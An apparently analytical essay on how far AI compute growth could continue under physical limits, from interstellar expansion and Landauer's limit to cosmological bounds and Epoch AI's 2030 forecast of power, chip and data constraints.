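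Humanity is not in that position, because it uses only about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. Its energy use could grow much faster than 3/t until demand overtakes the supply within reach. These estimates of when that would happen assume, very generously, that collectors set off today in all directions at the speed of light, that each star is as bright as the Sun, and that the collectors capture all of its light on arrival. AI power use that started at 30 gigawatts and doubled every year would overtake the supply in about 66 years, only 12 years after it had used up the Sun's output. It would then be using the output of some 4,800 stars. Energy use that grew by 2.3% a year from 12 terawatts would overtake the supply after about 2,100 years.

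### The light cage

Other writers have found the same limit by asking how fast a civilization would have to spread to supply its own growth. If it settles new space only when it needs to, and each region supports a fixed amount of activity, growth at a rate r makes the occupied volume grow at r and its radius at r/3. The frontier of a sphere of radius R then has to move at rR/3, which equals the speed of light, c, when

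R = 3c/r

Beyond that radius exponential growth is impossible. At 2% a year the radius is 150 light-years, and at 1% it is 300.

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner argued that emigration to other worlds could not solve overpopulation on Earth, even with perfect technology. World population was then growing by 2% a year. According to Mullan and Haqq-Misra, he calculated that the frontier of settlement would have to move at the speed of light by about 2500, when it would be some 160 light-years from Earth.

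The growth rates he used have not lasted. At his 7% a year, world energy use would have grown from 6.6 terawatts to about 250 by 2024, more than 12 times the real figure. He also fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population data and found that it became infinite in 2026. The title of a 1960 paper he cited gave the exact date, Friday, November 13. On that day, about 8.3 billion people were alive, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year. Mullan and Haqq-Misra redid his expansion calculation with growth of 0.87% to 1.23%. As the formula implies, the frontier still reaches the speed of light with slower growth, but further away, at about 230 to 330 light-years, between 2900 and 3400.

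In 2002 Colin McInnes, an engineer, named this boundary the "light cage". *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) summarizes his calculation that a civilization growing 1% a year from a sphere the size of the Earth would reach the cage after 8,000 years, at a radius of 300 light-years. The 8,000-year figure is doubtful because it assumes people could fill empty space as densely as they fill the Earth, but the radius depends only on the growth rate and the speed of light.

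The cage would be smaller with realistic ships. Wiley assumes that they fly at a tenth of the speed of light and that each colony needs a few decades before it can send out ships of its own, so the frontier advances at about half the ships' speed. The cage then shrinks to 15 light-years and contains only 52 stars, and the civilization reaches it after 7,000 years instead of 8,000. One voyage could cross the whole region, so interstellar travel would provide almost no relief from exponential growth, even at the beginning.

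McInnes thought that a civilization that reached the limit would collapse unless it had first switched to logistic growth, which levels off at a ceiling. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) build on this to explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations in a galaxy old enough for one to have filled it several times over. They suggest that rapid growth may be unsustainable on a galactic scale, as it has often been on Earth. Any civilizations that exist would then have grown slowly from the start, slowed down in time, or collapsed. Their main example of collapse is Easter Island, where they believe the loss of resources contributed to a large fall in population.

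Wiley uses Easter Island to argue the opposite, because its collapse did not spread to any other Polynesian island. A starship might carry 200 colonists and take 20 years to build and fuel. With so little traffic, he argues, overcrowding on one world could hardly harm its neighbors, and each new colony would raise the odds that some of the civilization survived. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) accepts that even modest exponential growth soon meets physical limits, but finds no reason for this to cause a permanent collapse instead of a slowdown. A civilization also would not have to be growing quickly to send out ships. The paper considers colonies that launch one ship every 10,000 years, at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light and with a range of about 33 light-years. Because stars drift relative to one another, each colony keeps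 meeting new ones, and the descendants of a single world would populate the whole galaxy within 100 million to a billion years.

That side of the argument seems stronger. The light cage rules out exponential growth at a constant rate for any technology that can't exceed the speed of light, though such a technology could still fill a galaxy slowly.

### Self-replicating probes

The fastest proposals for filling a galaxy use machines that copy themselves. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, would land on an asteroid in a new system, build copies of itself from local material and send them to other stars. The home civilization would need to build only the first few. If every probe made one copy every 500 years, the probes would outnumber the galaxy's stars after 37 doublings, or about 18,000 years. Light takes 75,000 years to reach the galaxy's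 far edge. The number of probes could therefore grow exponentially only while unclaimed stars remained nearby, and after that their spread would depend on how fast the frontier moved.

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives a simple formula for that speed. If each hop covers a distance d at speed v, and a probe needs a time T to build the next one, the frontier advances at

d / (d/v + T)

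If expansion proceeds in hops of 10 light-years at half the speed of light, each flight lasts 20 years. With 500 years of building after every hop, the frontier moves at about 2% of the speed of light and takes 3.9 million years to reach the far edge of the galaxy. If building takes ten years, the frontier moves at a third of the speed of light and gets there in 225,000 years.

The most ambitious design is in Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, two researchers then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wanted to know whether a civilization could reach other galaxies as well as other stars. Their replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Large fixed launchers at home would accelerate it, so it would need to carry only the fuel for slowing down at the other end. That fuel still makes up most of the launch weight:

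| Rocket used to slow down | Speed (share of light speed) | Weight at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tons |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms |

They calculate that launching probes toward the whole reachable universe would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours.

This result depends heavily on the assumed mass of 30 grams, for which no engineering design exists. Armstrong and Sandberg argue from nature that a one-gram acorn can build a large structure that makes more acorns. They also mention a much more cautious design from 1980, which weighed 500 tons, about 17 million times as much, and took 500 years to copy itself. If the energy needed rises in proportion to mass, the six hours of the Sun's entire output become about 11,000 years. A single galaxy would require far less energy because the probes could copy themselves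 from star to star, so the heavier design is much less of an obstacle there. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that a fission rocket could extract 90% of the energy theoretically available in its fuel, and say that this may be their least conservative assumption.

They present the work as exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. They make a good case that some future technology could reach a galaxy. But none of the designs moves faster than light, so the 3/t limit applies to them too.

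The limit also applies between galaxies. Galaxies are spread through three dimensions, so an expansion beyond the Milky Way's disk would again grow with the cube of time. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes the astronomer David Kipping's simplified version of earlier models of such an expansion. The model's three main inputs are how often a galaxy begins to produce probes, how fast the probes travel, and when in the history of the universe the first ones appear. The growth rate of the civilization that builds them is not an input.

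Projections of replication give absurd totals if they ignore the supply of material. The Open University's *how long would it take colonise the galaxy* describes hypothetical settlers who cover 10 light-years per century and reach the opposite side of the galaxy after a million years. If their population doubled every 25 years, it would double 40,000 times on the way and reach a number with more than 12,000 digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

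### Growing without more resources

A civilization can exceed the cubic limit for a time by doing more with each unit of energy or matter. If the resources within reach grow at a rate of 3/t and the computation from each joule grows at a rate e, total compute grows at 3/t + e. The rate e does not depend on the speed of light, and it could be the larger term for the first few decades.

Efficiency gains run out, however, for any task that needs a minimum amount of energy. In *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022), Murphy gives the example of lighting, which became about 1,000 times as efficient in the 500 years between candles and LEDs. LEDs already turn about 30% of their energy into light, so they can improve by at most a factor of about three. Computing has much more room to improve. If it eventually became a trillion times as efficient, compute that doubled every year would exceed what all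 the stars within light's reach could support after about 108 years instead of 66.

Economic value might be able to grow for longer, since people can come to prefer things that take less energy to produce. Many economists expect the economy to "decouple" from physical resources in this way. Murphy replies that people will always need food, and that even a life spent in virtual worlds would need computers and the power to run them. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), a University of Chicago paper, uses simple models of the economy and the climate to conclude that productivity growth at its historical rate could support economic and population growth totaling 1.2% a year. That is about half of Murphy's 2.3% and far below the growth rate of AI compute. Economists and physicists still disagree about whether value could keep growing for millennia with no increase in energy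 use.

Gains from better software would not need a galaxy of computers, so if the curve depends on those gains to keep going, it does not imply that computers will fill the Milky Way.

Growth could also stay fast locally. A probe that landed in an empty system might double its computing capacity every year until it had used up the star's resources, much as AI might do here, and the same could then happen at the next star. McInnes considered a civilization that grew exponentially at its frontier and leveled off behind it, and found that it could fill the galaxy in a few million years. Each colony would grow explosively for decades, while the total for the galaxy grew by a small fraction of a percent a year.

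### Signal delay across a galaxy

A galaxy full of computers would not work as a single machine, because its parts could not exchange results quickly enough. The table shows how long light takes to cross various distances and how many operations one chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s completes in that time.

| Distance | Time for a one-way signal | Operations by one chip while it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Across a data center (1 km) | 3 microseconds | 3 × 10⁹ |
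| Halfway around the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Across a swarm of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun | 17 minutes | 10¹⁸ |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 3 × 10²⁷ |

In the time a message takes to cross the galaxy, a single current chip could repeat Grok 4's entire training run six times. A message between two randomly chosen stars would have less distance to cover, but it would still usually take tens of thousands of years, and the reply would take just as long.

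This matters because many computations need frequent communication. When developers train a neural network on thousands of chips, the chips process different pieces of data and then combine their results before starting the next step, and a large run has many thousands of steps. If each step needed a round trip across the galaxy, the run could complete only 50,000 steps in ten billion years. Some problems, such as a search through many independent possibilities, divide into pieces that need no contact until the end. A galaxy could work on one of those, but an answer from the far side would take at least 100,000 years to arrive.

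For most other purposes it would contain billions of separate computers. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* reaches a similar conclusion about societies. Once messages take longer than cultures take to change, no government could coordinate its colonies, and a species spread across the galaxy would consist of many civilizations that share only an origin. Computers that kept improving would diverge in the same way, because news of a better algorithm would take 100,000 years to arrive from the far side of the galaxy.

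The maximum size of any one machine therefore depends on how long its users will wait. If a signal has to cross the machine and return within a year, the machine can be at most half a light-year wide. In our part of the galaxy, a machine that size could include only one star, the Sun, whose output is roughly a hundred-billionth of the total in the last column of the galactic projections. A training run that had to finish within a year could not use more power than that, even if every other star in the Milky Way already had its own computers.

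## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

A computer that must return an answer within a year can draw on only one star, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The amount of computation that power could support depends on the minimum energy each operation needs. Physicists have derived several limits, which differ by dozens of orders of magnitude because they assume different kinds of computer.

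### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases heat. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0 without regard to whether it held a 0 or a 1, so that two possible states become one. As Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains, the underlying laws of physics never merge two states, so the lost information has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules and raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At an absolute temperature T, the heat released is at least

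E = kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so its input can always be recovered and it requires no minimum energy. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so AND loses some information.

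Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts the limit into FLOP. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one loses 8 bits, and a small allowance for intermediate steps brings the total to about 10. The limit is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

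Both ends of that range are uncertain. An H100 delivers only about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision, and starting from 10¹² would leave 7.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. The upper end is based on ten erasures per operation, which is close to the fewest possible. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates, most of which lose information, so a conventional design might reach its limit at around 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

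Computers have approached Landauer's limit at a fairly steady pace. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) cites a finding that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 18 months for more than six decades. At that pace, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude would close in about 32 years.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer thought that most real computation would need many irreversible steps, so its minimum energy would rise with its length. But *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) recounts how Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run reversibly. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the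 gate again undoes the step. Bennett's computer runs a program reversibly, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backward, which returns its working memory to its blank state without erasing anything.

This takes about twice as many steps and enough memory for every intermediate result. The computer can save memory by storing only a few checkpoints and recomputing the results between them, but that takes even more steps. Each extra checkpoint doubles the length of the calculation it can finish cleanly and nearly triples the number of steps. With ten checkpoints, Bennett's method covers 512 stages in 19,683 moves, about 38 times as many as running straight through.

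Those extra moves matter because each one releases some heat unless it happens infinitely slowly. In Thumann and Soloveichik's model, a reversible move that lasts a time τ releases heat proportional to 1/τ. Erasing a checkpoint also releases heat proportional to 1/τ, plus Landauer's minimum, which is the same at any speed. A fast computer may therefore save energy by erasing its checkpoints, while a slow one should rarely erase. Thumann and Soloveichik prove that the schedule that releases the least heat over a long calculation repeats a reversible block followed by one erasure. With ten checkpoints, the longest possible block is 256 stages, so even an extremely slow machine must release, on average, 1/256 of the heat of an erasure per stage.

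Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, proved that for any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings, the minimum heat per operation rises in proportion to its speed. Isolating the computer would avoid this, but isolation is very hard to maintain. For example, one well-known design computes with frictionless billiard balls that bounce off each other. Bennett calculated that the gravity of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would be enough to scramble the balls' motion within about a hundred collisions.

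Reversible computing therefore saves energy by using more hardware. Each component must run a thousand times slower to cut the heat per operation a thousandfold, so keeping the same total speed takes a thousand times as many components. Larger machines benefit more. Because heat escapes through the surface, the speed of an irreversible computer of radius r can grow only as r², whereas Earley finds that the speed of a reversible one can grow as r^(5/2). If both became 100 times wider, the irreversible computer could run 10,000 times as fast and the reversible one 100,000 times as fast, with each part of the reversible computer running at a tenth of its original speed.

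Errors also limit how much energy reversible computing can save. In *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues showed that if each bit in a reversible circuit has a probability p of flipping at every step, at most (1 − 2p)² of the information in the circuit survives each step. With an error rate of 1%, less than 2% survives 100 steps. They also proved that to remain useful, such a circuit must grow exponentially with the number of steps, unless it receives fresh blank bits along the way. A computer that runs indefinitely has to make those bits by erasing old ones, which uses the energy required by Landauer's principle. The amount of energy depends on the error rate, so a very reliable reversible computer could still use much less energy than an irreversible one.

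Reversible circuits could save energy long before computers approach Landauer's limit. In a conventional chip, clearing a bit throws away the electrical energy that stored it, which is far more than kT ln 2. *RENESIS* (2026) presents software that redesigns ordinary circuits to recover this energy, though the redesigned circuits slow down roughly in proportion to the energy saved. The gains so far are modest. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Vaire's reversible test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation.

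### The Margolus–Levitin bound and the ultimate laptop

Quantum mechanics appears to limit the speed of even a perfectly reversible computer. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If each operation requires such a change, the maximum number of operations per second is

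2E / πħ

or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. E is the energy the computer contains while it runs, so the bound does not require it to use up any energy. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that quantum computers already reach the bound if E includes only the energy of the interactions that operate their logic gates.

Lloyd, an engineer at MIT, applied the bound to a one-kilogram, one-liter "ultimate laptop". Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits. To use all that energy for computing, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at almost 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to make fewer than one error per ten billion operations to avoid overheating. Even then, removing the errors could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly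 more than the Sun's total output.

A kilogram of ordinary matter could do much less. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, the electrical forces between particles could change each bit about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, about 170 times the sunlight reaching the Earth. Unless nearly all its operations were reversible, heat would limit its speed to far below what quantum mechanics allows.

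In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) disputes that energy alone limits the speed of computation. He describes a quantum system that occupies many stages of a calculation at once. As it advances, it passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, even if the calculation has a billion steps. The whole calculation then takes about as long as the minimum time the bound sets for flipping one bit. But the design needs an extra quantum bit for every step, so longer calculations need larger machines. Jordan concludes that a real speed limit also depends on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. Lloyd's figure is therefore less secure than Landauer's limit, but it is so far beyond any practical computer that the uncertainty hardly affects the forecast.

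### Wires, distance and Markov's objection

Markov (2014) argues in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that such limits are too loose to matter to people who build computers. He cites physical arguments that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, could continue for 150 or 600 years, while the chip industry expected only 10 to 20. The 150-year figure is his reading of Lloyd, who himself estimated 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop.

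Wiring is one of the tighter limits. As wires get thinner, their resistance rises, so chips need amplifiers, called repeaters, to keep signals moving. When Markov wrote, repeaters made up 50% to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips, and wires and repeaters used 30% to 60% of the energy. A signal could no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle. Reversible logic would do little to reduce these losses, since a wire that carries a bit unchanged is already logically reversible. Heat was another constraint. Transistors were shrinking faster than their power use was falling, so some had to stay switched off.

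Distance also limits how much parallel processors can speed up a calculation. In t steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions there are about t³ of these, each performing at most t steps, for a total of about t⁴. A calculation with T total steps therefore takes at least about T^¼ steps of elapsed time, however many processors are available. For a calculation of 10²⁴ steps, the minimum is around a million. On a flat chip the exponent is one third, so the minimum is around 100 million. The same geometry limits an expanding civilization to cubic growth.

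Markov's argument is convincing for the next few decades, but engineering limits can turn out to be wrong. A standard formula in optics implied that lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometers could not print features of 65 nanometers, yet manufacturers used them for several generations of chips with even smaller features. Moore's law also describes only how many transistors fit on a chip, while most of the recent growth in AI training compute has come from spending more money. Markov's limits make rapid growth harder to sustain, but they don't set a maximum for a civilization with centuries to redesign its computers and the energy of a star to run them.

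### Using a star's whole output

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, sets the maximum computation an irreversible computer can get from a star's power. The Sun's output could power 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second at 300 kelvin. Assuming ten erasures per FLOP, this is 1.3 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s, enough to repeat the arithmetic of Grok 4's training run 2.6 × 10¹⁹ times a second.

Suppose again that AI uses 30 gigawatts and gets 10¹² FLOP from each joule, for a total of 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. The table shows how long compute could keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chip sales, if chips eventually reached Landauer's limit.

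| Power source | Erasures per second at 300 K | FLOP/s | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 6 × 10³⁷ | 6 × 10³⁶ | 36 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁶ | 59 |
| 100 billion Suns | 1.3 × 10⁵⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 87 |

Raising chips' efficiency to Landauer's limit adds only about 19 years to the earlier projection, which assumed that chips never became more efficient. The last row again ignores travel time.

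Cooling the computers would help, because kT ln 2 falls with temperature. At 30 kelvin each joule would pay for ten times as many erasures as at 300. But a cold surface radiates heat much more slowly. To give off a power L at temperature T, it needs an area of

A = L / σT⁴

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. For the Sun's output at 300 kelvin, that is the area of a sphere with a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 kelvin the area is 10,000 times larger and the radius 172 times the Earth's distance, nearly six times as far out as Neptune. If the sphere were 4 millimeters thick, like the one in Murphy's calculation, it would take over 60 times as much material as all the planets contain.

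Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, derives a more exact formula for the number of operations per second at Landauer's limit:

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T\*)

T\* is the temperature of the star's surface, about 5,800 kelvin for the Sun. The last factor is the share of the sunlight that a perfect engine could turn into useful work. The 4/3 arises because radiation carries away more entropy than its energy divided by its temperature. At 300 kelvin, the result is about 26% higher than the simple estimate.

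For a large sphere, the computing rate r grows only as the fourth root of the area, so doubling the material increases r by about 20%. The gains from cooling are also limited, because radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at 2.7 kelvin. Cooling from 300 kelvin to that temperature would allow about 110 times as much computation per joule, which is equal to five years of growth at the current rate.

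A Matrioshka brain is a proposed design for getting more computation from a star by nesting shells around it, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that at Landauer's limit the inner shells don't increase the total number of operations, which depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell. Nesting might still help computers that are far less efficient than the limit. If there were too little material to surround the star, it would be best to build as close to it as the equipment could survive.

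### Forethought's budget

Forethought estimated that AI's effective compute could grow by about 32 orders of magnitude before reaching such limits. The table divides this growth into parts and shows how long each would take if effective compute grew at the recent growth rate of either chip sales or frontier training runs.

| Source of growth | OOMs | Years at 2.5× a year | Years at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
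| Better chips | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| More chips, using energy on Earth | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 9 | 23 | 13 |
| Better software | 12 | 30 | 17 |
| Total | 32 | 80 | 46 |

To estimate how much chips could improve, Forethought uses an Epoch AI estimate that current technology could improve about 200-fold, and assumes that new technology could then reach Landauer's limit. To estimate how much chip production on Earth could grow, it supposes that AI's share of the world's electricity, which it puts at 0.1% to 0.3%, could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Collecting the rest of the Sun's light would multiply that by about a billion.

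The hardware alone accounts for 20 orders of magnitude, or 50 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year, the rate of chip sales. Software would improve at the same time. If it tripled effective compute every year, to pick an illustrative rate, its 12 orders of magnitude would be used up in 25 years, and further growth would depend on hardware. Adding 100 billion stars would contribute another 11 orders of magnitude, or 28 more years of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

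Forethought calls this a rough research note. The software estimate is the weakest part, because it is based on a comparison with human learning rather than on a physical law. Its range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude spans a factor of a million. The last 4 orders of magnitude in chip technology are also doubtful, since no existing technology comes near that efficiency, though reversible computing could in principle exceed it.

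The sunlight figure has the firmest basis in physics but is the least reliable as a forecast. Although the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, that doesn't show that anyone could build the collectors. The production estimate could even be too low. Under Forethought's factors, AI gets less than 1% of the Sun's output, because it starts from a few gigawatts and never gets more than about 30% of the world's electricity. Giving AI all of the Sun's output would add at least two orders of magnitude, or about six years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. An error of that size in any one part of the budget would matter little to a forecast spanning millennia.

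### Computing in an accelerating universe

Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, looked for a limit that would apply to any civilization, however far it spread. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and they assume that the cause is a cosmological constant, a form of energy in empty space whose density never changes. Under that assumption, galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, recede from us faster than light and can never affect us again. The distance to the horizon is c/H, where H is the rate of expansion, or about 14 billion light-years.

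Krauss and Starkman imagine self-replicating machines that leave home at nearly the speed of light, convert all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it back. Radiation can get home only from within half the distance to the horizon, a region with an eighth of the volume. The expansion of space also thins out the matter before the machines reach it and weakens the radiation on its way back, which together leave only an eighth of that region's energy. The usable energy is therefore one sixty-fourth of the energy in the matter within the horizon, or 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules by their estimate. Allowing for the effect of today's matter on the expansion would roughly double this, but they use the simpler figure in the rest of the calculation.

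To convert this into bits, they need the lowest temperature at which a computer could run. The horizon gives off a faint radiation with a temperature of

T = ħH / 2πk

or about 2.8 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that would take a constant supply of energy. Landauer's cost at this temperature is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules per bit. Dividing the usable energy by this gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most that anyone could ever process in one place.

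They conclude that Moore's law could continue for at most 600 years. That allows 400 doublings of 18 months each, which multiply a quantity by 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. But this calculation effectively starts from a single bit, and AI already erases about 10³¹ bits a year, assuming 3 × 10²² FLOP/s and ten erasures per FLOP. If annual use kept doubling every 18 months, the total would reach the limit in about 440 years.

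AI chip sales have recently doubled every nine months. If computation grew at that rate from today's level, it would reach the limit after 296 doublings, or 222 years. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the starting level would move that date by less than eight years. The temperature matters more, as the table shows.

| Energy available | Total erasures | Years until used up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion Suns for 10 billion years, at 300 K | 4 × 10⁷⁵ | 111 |
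| Krauss and Starkman's total, at 300 K | 1.2 × 10⁸⁸ | 142 |
| Krauss and Starkman's total, at the horizon's temperature | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ | 222 |

No civilization could grow this way for the full 222 years. Energy from the most distant sources would take billions of years to arrive, and space would need roughly a trillion years to cool from 2.7 kelvin to the horizon's temperature. A civilization that waited could process far more bits than one that did not, but it could not double its computation every nine months in the meantime.

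Sending computers out to process information where they find matter, and return only the results, would not raise the limit. Each computer would lose contact with home after a finite time, and Krauss and Starkman calculate that the computers together could process about a sixth as much as a central computer. Reversible computing might exceed the limit of 10¹²⁰, because the calculation includes Landauer's minimum energy for every bit, though a reversible computer would still use energy to correct its errors.

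The result also depends on how the universe expands. If the acceleration increased with time, the limits would be much stricter. If it stopped permanently, the horizon would disappear, and this argument would no longer cap the total. The first row of the table would stay the same, because the Milky Way's gravity holds its stars together while the space between distant galaxies expands.

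## What will slow the growth of compute on Earth, and could space extend it?

The laws of physics allow several more decades of growth at present rates, but the supply of chips, electricity, data and money will limit AI developers sooner. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how far most of these constraints would let training runs grow by 2030. More than two years later, we can begin to check that forecast.

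### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, the compute used in frontier training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. For each constraint on growth, Epoch AI projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and calculated the largest training run that share would allow. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months.

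| Constraint | Projected for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

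Power looked like the tightest constraint. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. No single site seemed likely to supply quite that much, so the largest runs would probably have to use several. US data centers might have 90 gigawatts in total by 2030. Other uses would take 60, and the best-supplied AI company could perhaps put a quarter of the remaining 30 into one run.

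The supply of chips depended mainly on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, which joins the memory to a processor. Factories had plenty of capacity to make the processors. Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Its middle estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

To estimate the limit set by data, Epoch AI used the rule that a model's size and its training data should grow in proportion. The web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text (a token is a word or part of one), some 30 times as much as the largest known training sets. A model trained on all of it could also be 30 times larger, so training it would take 900 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the supply. The estimate left out synthetic data, which AI models generate.

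Delays between chips matter because data must pass through a model's layers one after another, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer. Larger batches let developers process more data at once, but beyond a certain size they speed up learning very little, so a bigger model needs more batches in sequence. Epoch AI calculated that a nine-month run could reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if all exchanges stayed within groups of eight closely linked chips. Exchanges between groups take longer and could lower the limit to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

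### How the constraints stand in late 2026

Training compute has kept up with the forecast so far. At the measured growth rate of fivefold a year, it would rise from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029.

Power has not yet stopped this growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of research updated in November 2026, estimates that the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. The record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Colossus 2 now has nearly a gigawatt. At that pace, the record would pass 5 gigawatts, the top of the range forecast for 2030, in late 2028.

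Developers have managed this partly by building quickly. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, about as long as a gas or solar plant takes. The grid expands much more slowly. In 2024, new US power plants waited about five years for a connection, and transmission lines took about ten years to complete. Developers can avoid some of the wait by paying for their own power plants. In 2024, a gas plant cost between $900 and $2,500 per kilowatt of capacity, while enough H100s to use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Epoch AI estimated that building and running all the plants would add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware, rising to 40% by 2030 because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were becoming more efficient. It thought going much beyond 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort.

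Local opposition may be harder to overcome with money. In the 2026 midterm elections, US voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centers, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*. Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, include organized resistance among several barriers that affect one another. For example, larger data centers relieve a technical limit, but they cost more, use more energy and provoke more opposition. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that such remedies allow only temporary growth and risk an eventual collapse. Their account of these interactions is plausible, but it consists of diagrams without quantities, so we can't use it to predict when growth would stop.

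The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run forecast for 2030 would take chips equivalent to almost 20 million H100s, about 13 times what Colossus 2 has. Even if the record for computing capacity at a single site keeps doubling every seven months, no site will reach that total before 2029.

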